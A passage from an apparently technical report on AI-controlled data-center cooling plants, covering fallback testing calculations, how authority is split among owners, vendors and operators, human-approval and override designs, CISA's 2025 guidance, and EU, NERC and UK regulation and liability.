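The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If a fallback develops 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one every ten years, and staff test it yearly, the chance that it is unready at a random moment is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, the chance is about 0.4%.

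Multiplying by how often the plant loses the service gives the yearly chance of a loss with no working fallback. For one loss every five years:

| Test interval | Chance that the fallback is unready | Yearly chance of a loss with no working fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Yearly | 5% | 1% |
| Never | 33% | 6.7% |

The last row needs a different calculation because, if nobody tests the fallback, only a real loss reveals a hidden failure. Failures occur 0.1 times a year and losses 0.2 times, so the failure comes first in one case out of three.

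The rate of 0.1 a year is an assumption, because nobody appears to have published a rate for the fallback of an AI-controlled plant. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses hypothetical but realistic figures that add up to about 0.036 hidden failures a year for a safety function with one sensor, one logic unit and one valve. A cooling plant's fallback has many more parts and isn't built to the same standard, so 0.1 may be too low.

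#### When the formula holds

The formula holds only when losses are rare compared with tests. HSE's rule of thumb is that the number of losses per year multiplied by the test interval in years should be much less than one. With a loss every five years, the result is 0.017 for monthly tests, which easily meets the rule, and 0.2 for yearly tests, which only roughly meets it.

If a poor connection trips the watchdog every week, the handovers themselves serve as tests, because the first one after a hidden failure reveals it. With only 0.1 hidden failures a year, the plant can't have the 2.6 failed handovers a year (52 × 5%) that the formula gives for yearly testing. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend counting successful responses to real events alongside scheduled tests. For one strict safety target, they calculate that a function needed 20 times a year would require 359 tests a year, which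 would be unrealistic and would probably wear out the equipment. A dropout that ends before the watchdog trips doesn't count as a test, because the fallback never runs.

The calculation also assumes that the loss of the service and the failure of the fallback have separate causes. A voltage dip can cut off the gateway and stop the chillers in the same second, in which case multiplying the two probabilities gives an answer that is far too low.

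Another assumption is that each test leaves the fallback as good as new, which depends on promptly repairing any fault it finds. Lundteigen and Rausand account for repair delays by adding the failure rate multiplied by the repair time. If a replacement part takes a month to arrive, this adds 0.1 × 1/12, or about 0.8%, which is twice the figure for monthly testing. But staff know about the fault during that month, so they can keep an extra chiller running or stop using AI control until the part arrives.

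Fallback rules become outdated as soon as someone adds a chiller, moves a sensor or widens the service's operating range, so the plant needs testing after each such change as well as on a regular schedule.

### Ways of testing the control logic

Staff can switch the plant to the fallback on a schedule, alternate days of AI and rule-based control, or run the fallback in parallel without letting it control the equipment. The costs below assume a plant that uses 500 kW under local rules and 10% less under AI control, with electricity at 10 cents per kWh.

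| Method | What it exercises | Lost savings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour switch every month | The handover, the local rules and the machines | About $240 |
| Local rules one day in ten | The same, and it measures the savings | About $4,400 |
| Alternating days | The same, with a faster measurement | About $21,900 |
| Running in parallel | The program and the sensors it reads | None |

#### Scheduled switches

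A cooling plant can take about two hours to settle after a handover, so a scheduled switch to local control should last longer than that. Starting the switch with the button that ends AI control tests the local rules but not the watchdog. Blocking the service's commands at the gateway tests both, and blocking only the incoming half of the connection tests a failure that is harder to detect.

Staff may start a spare chiller before a test to make it safer, but this hides any loss of margin, because a real failure would begin with only the machines the service had left running. Some tests should therefore start with only those machines running, and staff should agree in advance on a temperature at which they will stop the test.

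Weather limits what a test can find. Suppose a quarter of the hidden failures show up only near full load, and staff test the switch to local control on mild mornings except for one hot day a year. The average chance that the fallback isn't ready is then about 1.6% instead of 0.4%, mostly because of the failures that only the yearly hot-day test can find.

#### Alternating days

When a facility alternates daily between AI and local control, a hidden failure in the fallback lasts about a day on average, and the chance that the fallback is unready drops to about 0.03%. If the only purpose is to test the fallback, this is poor value, because a monthly switch gets most of the benefit for about a hundredth of the cost. Alternating days makes sense in the first months of a service, when the owner also wants to know the savings.

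Because the Trane trials switched daily, they also could not show what happens to a fallback that sits idle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats them as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout. An owner whose plant has run under AI control for three years can't assume that its rules are in the same condition as those in the trials.

#### Running in parallel

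In parallel running, the reverse of shadow mode, the BMS calculates and records the sequence's commands every few minutes while the service controls the plant. The Trane team compared the two sets of decisions mainly to check its software, but the same comparison can also check the rules.

The local sequence's commands will often differ from the cloud service's, because the service saves energy by choosing differently, so an alarm on every difference would be useless. Better signs of trouble are a sequence that has stopped producing commands, a command that never changes with the load, a missing sensor value, or a command for 1,000 kW of cooling when the load is 1,200 kW. The sequence also needs the tracking used for bumpless transfer, or its stored setpoint will drift from the one in use.

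Parallel running can't show whether a valve moves, a standby chiller starts or the handover works. HSE shows the effect of incomplete testing with the example of a shutdown valve that staff can test fully only every four years. On HSE's illustrative figures, the valve's average chance of failing when needed is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months cuts this to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests would leave it at 1.4%, because the faults they miss stay hidden until the full test.

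The same arithmetic shows the benefit of combining parallel running with real switches. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.1 hidden failures a year are in the program and its sensors, where parallel running reveals them almost at once, and 0.04 are in the handover and the machines. With parallel running and one switch a year, the fallback is unready about 2% of the time. With parallel running and a monthly switch, it is unready about 0.2% of the time.

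Staff also need drills in running the plant by hand, because their skill fades while software runs it, and none of these tests provides that practice.

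## Who holds authority over the plant

Staff who can run the plant by hand hold one part of the authority over it. The vendor, the company that maintains the BMS and the engineers who wrote the operating limits may hold other parts, and a contract that promises the owner "full control" doesn't settle who holds which. Operational authority is easier to trace as five separate powers:

| Power | Example | What the holder needs |
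|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | Capping the chilled water at 45°F | Access to the limits, and the reasons for them |
| Issuing commands | Sending a setpoint of 46°F | A working path to the equipment |
| Overriding commands | Writing 43°F into a higher BACnet slot | Access, and a way to recognize a bad command |
| Changing the software | Installing a new model or editing the BMS program | An administrator's account |
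| Running the plant without the service | Switching to the local rules for a week | Working rules and trained staff |

A party holds a power only if it can use that power in time and without the other party's help. Suppose the contract lets an owner change any limit, but only by sending a request that the vendor handles on the next working day. During an alarm on a Saturday night, the vendor holds that power because the owner cannot change a limit alone.

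Several parties can share authority over a plant. In the Trane trials, facility managers supplied the limits, Google's software issued the commands, BMS operators could override them, and the research team changed the software.

The power to change the software needs the most care, because someone who can edit the BMS program can loosen a limit, disconnect the override or delete the local rules.

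### Where the powers come apart

#### A button that staff don't know when to press

A night operator has an override button that returns the plant to its local rules. The screen shows one chiller running and the water at 44.8°F, just under its limit of 45°F. The operator can't tell from this whether the service is saving energy, as it does every night, or a failure is starting, and so doesn't have enough information to use the override well.

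Even a skilled operator would usually be wrong when pressing the button, because bad commands are rare. Suppose the service makes a harmful choice in one hour out of 1,000, and the operator recognizes 70% of these but wrongly distrusts the service in 5% of the other hours. In a year, the operator would press the button correctly about six times and wrongly about 438 times. CISA advises owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, and the same comparison applies to the operators watching it.

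In the earlier example of a 500 kW plant, though, a wrong press costs only about $5 for an hour on the local rules, while a missed failure could shut down a server hall. Managers should therefore tell staff that they will never have to justify pressing the button. They should also give staff better evidence, because 438 handovers a year is more than one a day, and each can unsettle the plant for two hours. The most useful addition to the screen is the temperature the service predicted, next to the one the plant measured.

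#### One vendor for the AI and the BMS

In the Trane trials, one company's software proposed the settings and another company's BMS checked them. An owner who buys both from the same vendor gets a simpler arrangement, because one team tests the two products together and there is no second supplier to blame when something breaks.

However, the check may be weaker because one wrong assumption or one compromised account can affect both products. If the vendor takes a share of the savings, it also earns more when the limits are loose. Formally, the owner still sets the limits and can override commands, but now does both through software that the vendor can change.

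The owner can test who holds authority by trying to change a limit without the vendor's help and checking whether the vendor can change it back. If the vendor can, the owner should keep at least one protection that the vendor can't change, such as a temperature limit set in the chiller's own controller under a separate password, or a wired thermostat from another supplier.

#### A vendor that changes a limit against the operator's wish

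Suppose a vendor learns that one type of chiller can freeze its water tubes at low setpoints, and that night it raises the minimum setpoint from 6°C to 8°C at every site. At one site, on the hottest day of the year, the air in a server hall is at 26°C and the limit is 27°C. Water that is two degrees warmer makes the air about two degrees warmer, so a change that protects the chillers pushes the servers over their limit.

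The vendor and the operator both have a good argument. The vendor has seen a fault at many sites, while the operator has never encountered it. Waiting for each customer to agree could ruin some chillers, but the operator knows what this plant needs today.

The best solution is to separate the limits on the service from the limits on the plant. The vendor can restrict or stop its own commands at any time, because the local rules then take over. It should not be able to change the limits that also bind those rules and the operator. CISA recommends that vendors tell customers when they find signs that an AI system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If such a warning included the freezing temperature and the affected chiller models, the operator could choose between the risk to the chillers and the risk to the servers.

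This solution only works if the plant has a working fallback. Without one, the vendor can't safely withdraw its service, and the operator would need the vendor's continued consent to keep the cooling running.

### "Always in control" at Google

Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that Google's data center operators are "always in control". This is true of only some of the five powers.

The operators' strongest power was the override. They could leave AI mode at any time, and their commands took precedence over the software's. They had also spent about two years reviewing its recommendations, so they knew its behavior better than a newly hired operator would. But Gamble and Gao report that the software's new methods surprised the operators. If good commands can be surprising, an operator can't conclude that a command is bad just because it is unexpected.

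Operators could probably run the plant without the service as well, using the on-site rules, although Google published no results from testing those rules.

The operators had only partial control over goals and limits. They wrote the cloud system's list of safety limits, and Gamble and Gao state that the operators kept full control of the operating boundaries. But the goal of using the least energy came with the system. The developers had also confined the software to a narrow range and planned to widen it, and the announcement doesn't mention whether operators could refuse.

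The software issued the commands. Operators had asked for this, so they gave up that power willingly. Gamble and Gao don't say who could change the models, but it was presumably the developers, who trained them on a growing body of data.

The phrase "always in control" is therefore fair in that operators had the final say on a command, but it is misleading if it suggests that they decided how the plant ran from hour to hour or what software ran it. This split in authority mattered less at Google than it would elsewhere, because the operators and developers worked for the same group of companies and a common manager could settle a dispute. In a dispute with an outside vendor, a customer would have to rely on the contract alone.

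### How much to hand over

Managers often describe these arrangements by the human's role. In TechTarget's *AI operating models*, a human "in the loop" approves each action, a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. The article's example of "out of the loop" is AI that adjusts cooling from live sensor data. Google's system also adjusted cooling this way, but its operators supervised it and could intervene. A single label for each system obscures such differences, so the three positions below are easier to judge by the powers they assign.

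#### Autonomous control within local limits

A rough calculation shows why Google's operators found it too laborious to carry out recommendations by hand. At the Trane trials' rate of 12 values every five minutes, an operator would have to enter 3,456 values a day. At ten seconds each, that would take 9.6 hours. A busy operator would soon approve values without checking them, and the approval step would then add delay without adding protection.

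On this view, people should spend their time on the limits, which apply to every command, including those sent overnight. Setpoint changes are also easy to reverse, and TechTarget recommends supervised autonomy for reversible actions within set policies. If the service sends 48°F instead of 45°F, the water warms gradually, the local check or an alarm catches the error, and someone corrects it.

This approach depends on correct limits, which the facility managers in the Trane trials found hard to write down in advance.

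#### Human approval of active control

An operator knows things that no sensor reports, for example that a contractor is cleaning a cooling tower that afternoon, or that a pump made a strange noise in the morning. If the service sends a command to start that tower or rely on that pump, the operator can refuse it, but the formulas in the BMS would let it through.

Approval also keeps people familiar with the plant, and CISA argues that human oversight maintains the training staff need in an emergency. It advises caution with AI that acts directly on equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. With an approval step, a person reviews the AI's decision before it reaches the equipment.

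An owner can require human approval for only some commands, which addresses the main objection, their volume. Small temperature changes could pass without approval, while chiller starts, changes to limits and new models would wait for a person. Under the Trane trials' two-hour limit on switching, a plant with three chillers would produce at most 36 starts and stops a day, and normally far fewer, so an operator can consider each one properly. If a building is unstaffed at night, the owner has to decide whether an unanswered request counts as approved or refused.

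This position doesn't suit liquid-cooled equipment that has to respond within seconds, because approval would come too late to help.

#### On-site hosting only

If an owner allows control software to run only on computers in the building, control no longer depends on the internet link or the cloud host, and an intruder in the vendor's systems has no open path for sending commands to the plant. CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on the premises or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. It also warns that companies based abroad may have to follow foreign governments' directions against a customer's interests. Local hosting limits what such a company could do to the customer.

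Zhan and colleagues' data center server and Vakhnovskyi's indoor farms show that it can work in practice.

A vendor that still administers the on-site computer can change its software, so the owner gains continuity but little authority. Full local control needs staff who can maintain the server and the model, and a single office building rarely has them. On-site software can also send bad commands, so it needs the same limits and overrides as cloud software.

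Of the three options, the best for an ordinary chilled-water plant seems to be letting the AI control temperatures on its own within local limits, while people approve chiller starts and stops and any change to limits or software. The plant has minutes to recover from a bad setpoint, and staff can concentrate on decisions that are rare or hard to undo. For a liquid-cooled loop with only seconds in reserve, the fast part of the control has to be on site.

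### The guidance of December 2025

CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology on December 3, 2025. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. The agencies wrote the guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, and its recommendations are voluntary, though they could become a standard in contracts or insurance.

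Its recommendations on control come close to the human-approval position:

- Limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop.
- Build in a way for every AI-run process to revert to conventional automation or manual control.
- Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below performance or safety requirements.
- Add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to existing safety and incident procedures.
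- Specify in contracts when AI features can be turned off, and give the operator control over this.

The guidance gives no threshold values, so each owner must set them from the plant's own records. It also leaves some doubt about how much approval it expects, since "limit" is weaker than "forbid". NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency and one of the nine, summarized the advice as putting a human in the loop for critical decisions. Moving a setpoint from 45°F to 46°F is hardly critical in most plants, but shutting down the second of two chillers may be.

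CISA is firmer about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, stating that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The cooling services described so far use other kinds of models, but a vendor might add a chatbot that explains alarms, and an operator might rely on it.

#### Data out, setpoints in

CISA encourages designs that push data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI persistent access to that network. When data has to cross into business networks, CISA recommends one-way transfer.

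If data can only flow out of the facility, as with a data diode, a remote control service cannot deliver its setpoints. Strictly following the advice to allow only one-way flow would make every remote control service advisory, with a person copying its setpoints into the BMS.

The agencies also discuss AI that directly influences control, so they evidently didn't mean to rule it out. Their wording allows for a "brokered" design. In a cooling plant, the service could write its setpoints to an intermediate server outside the control network, and the BMS could collect them every five minutes, accepting only the 12 values on its list. The service would have no standing access to the plant, but its setpoints would still reach the plant's controls.

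Another option is to train the model offsite and run it in the plant. The plant sends out readings all day and installs a new model perhaps once a month, after someone on site has tested it. One file then replaces more than 100,000 incoming values a month. That file deserves more scrutiny than any single setpoint, because it determines all of the next month's commands.

#### Losing the skill to run the plant by hand

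CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information if the AI misses it. The agencies offer no measurements of how quickly control room staff lose these skills, but the loss is plausible. An operator who used to choose chiller settings every day now watches software choose them, and new staff may never learn how.

Losing the cloud AI does little harm as long as the local rules work, because the building management system (BMS) can then run the plant automatically. The loss matters when those rules also fail or when a machine needs someone to restart it. At Microsoft's Sydney site, for example, staff had to restart chillers by hand before the water became too hot.

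Switching to the local rules every month tests the equipment, but it may not give each operator enough practice. If a plant has ten operators and one runs the plant by hand during each monthly test, each gets a turn about once every ten months. Plants with large teams need extra drills or a simulator.

The drills should include judging whether the AI is right. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. In a cooling plant, an instructor could cover one temperature display and ask the operator to judge whether the water is too warm from the pump speed, the chiller's power draw and the feel of the pipe. This practice also helps staff decide when to press the override button.

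### Is a cooling optimizer a "safety component" in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists these systems and includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Data centers can count as critical digital infrastructure, so whether an AI service that controls their cooling is high-risk depends mostly on the meaning of "safety component".

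The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, rewrote that definition. An AI system can now qualify by either of two routes, which *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes as purpose-based and consequence-based.

#### Purpose

A system qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A service that sets chilled-water temperatures to save electricity has a different purpose, and the new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for performance optimization unrelated to safety.

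The provider determines the intended purpose, according to recital 7 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the lawmakers' reasons, so a vendor's own description matters. Software sold to cut energy bills is on the safe side of the line, while software sold to stop chips from overheating is closer to it.

#### Consequence

A system also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its stated purpose. Whether a cooling service qualifies depends on the plant around it. If interlocks, local limits and a tested fallback keep a bad setpoint from causing harm, a failure should only waste energy. If the owner has removed the local rules, a failure of the same software could have much worse effects.

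The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support the same conclusion. Software that forecasts electricity demand to optimize a grid is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. Maintenance software for a gas pipeline is not high-risk either, because the existing safety systems remain independent. A fire alarm controller in a cloud computing center and AI that adjusts traffic lights are both high-risk. A cooling service resembles the traffic light system in that it acts on equipment directly, but a wrong traffic light can kill someone within seconds.

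The law is unclear on whether a risk to property alone makes an optimizer high-risk. The general definition mentions people and property, but Article 6(1b), which brings dangerous optimizers back into the high-risk group, mentions only health and safety. An optimizer whose failure could ruin servers but hurt nobody might therefore fall outside that group, though a court could decide otherwise.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A cooling optimizer meets only the second condition, because the plant can run without it but it doesn't directly protect anything. A machine-learning program that checks the optimizer's commands and blocks dangerous ones would meet both, so it could be high-risk even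 if the optimizer is not.

#### Which owners it covers

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, lists one more condition, that a government must have designated the organization using the AI as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same cooling service could then be high-risk in a designated data center and unregulated in an office building. The vendor might not know, because the user doesn't have to disclose its designation and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchasing documents.

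These readings rely on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on May 19, 2026, and the final version could differ. They are narrower than some lawyers expected. Before the amendment, Osborne Clarke warned in *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* that the original wording could cover all AI related to data center security. Under the current texts, an ordinary cooling optimizer with working local controls is probably not high-risk.

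#### Dates and duties

The duties for Annex III systems start on December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, they start on August 2, 2028. A system already in use by its start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model every day counts as a significant design change, but replacing the whole control method probably would.

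Vendors also lack the technical standards that would show them how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

If a service counts as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A stop button would not satisfy this if the staff can't tell when to press it. In a cooling plant, stopping safely also has to mean handing control to the local control rules, because stopping the cooling would be dangerous.

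Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers people's ability to override a high-risk system and the understanding they need to do so. It doesn't give the user power over the software. Another article requires the provider to correct, withdraw or disable a high-risk system that breaks the rules, so a vendor that restricts its service for safety reasons against an operator's wishes might be doing what the law requires.

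An owner can also take on the vendor's duties. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. An owner who starts relying on an energy optimizer to trigger emergency cooling might become the provider without realizing it. The original vendor then has to share documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

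### Offsite control of the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, for companies that own or run the high-voltage power system. The standards normally don't cover a data center that only buys electricity, but they are a useful comparison because they regulate remote control of equipment whose failure can spread.

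The central test for whether a computer falls under the rules is whether its loss, failure or misuse could, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs. Having spare equipment doesn't change the result. A remote service that sends output targets to a large power station every few minutes would very likely meet the test, but one that adjusts the air conditioning in the station's offices would not.

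By the same measure, the chilled-water loop described earlier, which takes 28 minutes to warm by 6 K, would fall outside, and the small liquid-cooled loop, which takes 25 seconds, would fall inside.

The CIP standards make the cloud hard to use for control, though they don't ban it by name. They apply to particular devices, and the owner has to document who has physical or network access to each one. A cloud customer usually can't find out which machine is running its program, let alone who can enter the room. NERC began work in 2023 on rules for third-party cloud services. For more important sites, the existing rules also require owners to be able to see when a vendor is connected remotely and cut the connection. Owners of cooling plants could copy that requirement at little cost.

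### UK advice on cloud-hosted control systems

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice in March 2024 on moving SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems to the cloud. Operators use SCADA software to monitor and control equipment across a site or region. Hosting it in the cloud goes further than the services in this report's main examples, because the operators' own screens and commands then depend on the cloud too.

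According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Security Guidance For Cloud-Hosted SCADA*, the NCSC stresses that moving SCADA to the cloud changes who manages the system, where its security boundary lies, how it connects and who has access. A project that looks like a change of server can therefore shift nearly all of the five powers. The agency didn't forbid the move. One of its security architects, quoted by the technology news site DIGIT, said the advice isn't a judgment that the cloud is right or wrong, and that each organization has to decide based on its own risks and technical needs.

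The NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written later with other agencies, lists eight principles, including limiting the exposure of connections, logging all of them, and preparing an isolation plan. For a remotely optimized cooling plant, an isolation plan would cover who may cut the link, how they do it, and how long the plant can then run on its own rules. The owner can't specify that time without having tested the fallback.

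NERC's rules bind the companies they cover and largely keep control systems out of the cloud. The UK advice lets owners decide whether to put them there. The EU classifies AI as high-risk based on what it is for and what its failure could do, so moving the same software from the cloud to an on-site server would not by itself change its classification.

### Who pays when the plant overheats

CISA recommends that owners agree on roles with the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and any company that integrates the two, partly to avoid confusion over who is liable after an incident, but it doesn't suggest how to divide the cost.

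Cloud software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits, which leaves most of the damage from a cooling failure uncovered. The 500 kW plant in the earlier example saves about $43,800 a year. If the vendor takes half of that, its yearly fee is $21,900. If an overheated hall then cost the owner $500,000, the owner would bear $478,100 of it. The cap is reasonable, because no company can insure half a million dollars of damage at each site out of a $21,900 fee.

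Because the owner carries most of the risk, it has a strong claim to the powers that limit the risk. The reverse is also reasonable. A party that insists on holding a power should pay when it uses that power badly:

| What went wrong | Who used or held the power | A reasonable division |
|---|---|---|
| The owner entered a limit in the wrong unit | Owner | Owner pays |
| The service sent a harmful command within the agreed limits | Vendor issued it, owner set the limits | Shared, with a cap for the vendor |
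| Staff ignored a clear warning | Owner | Owner pays |
| The vendor changed a plant limit without consent | Vendor | Vendor pays, without the usual cap |
| The local rules failed during an outage | Whoever maintains them, often a BMS contractor | That company pays |

The parties can apply a table like this only if they know who did what. CISA recommends recording the AI's actions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. If the service and the night operator share a BMS account, the log may show that someone set 48°F at 2:10 a.m. but not which of them did it.

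A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It lets people claim for injuries and damage to their private property, but not for damage to property used only for business. A visitor hurt by a cooling failure might have a claim against the software's maker, while a company whose servers were ruined would have to rely on its contract.

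A data center's customers usually have no contract with the AI vendor. If their agreement with the data center promises air below 27°C, the data center owes them compensation when the air reaches 30°C, whether the cause was an operator, a chiller or a remote model. The data center can recover that money from the vendor only as far as the contract between them allows.
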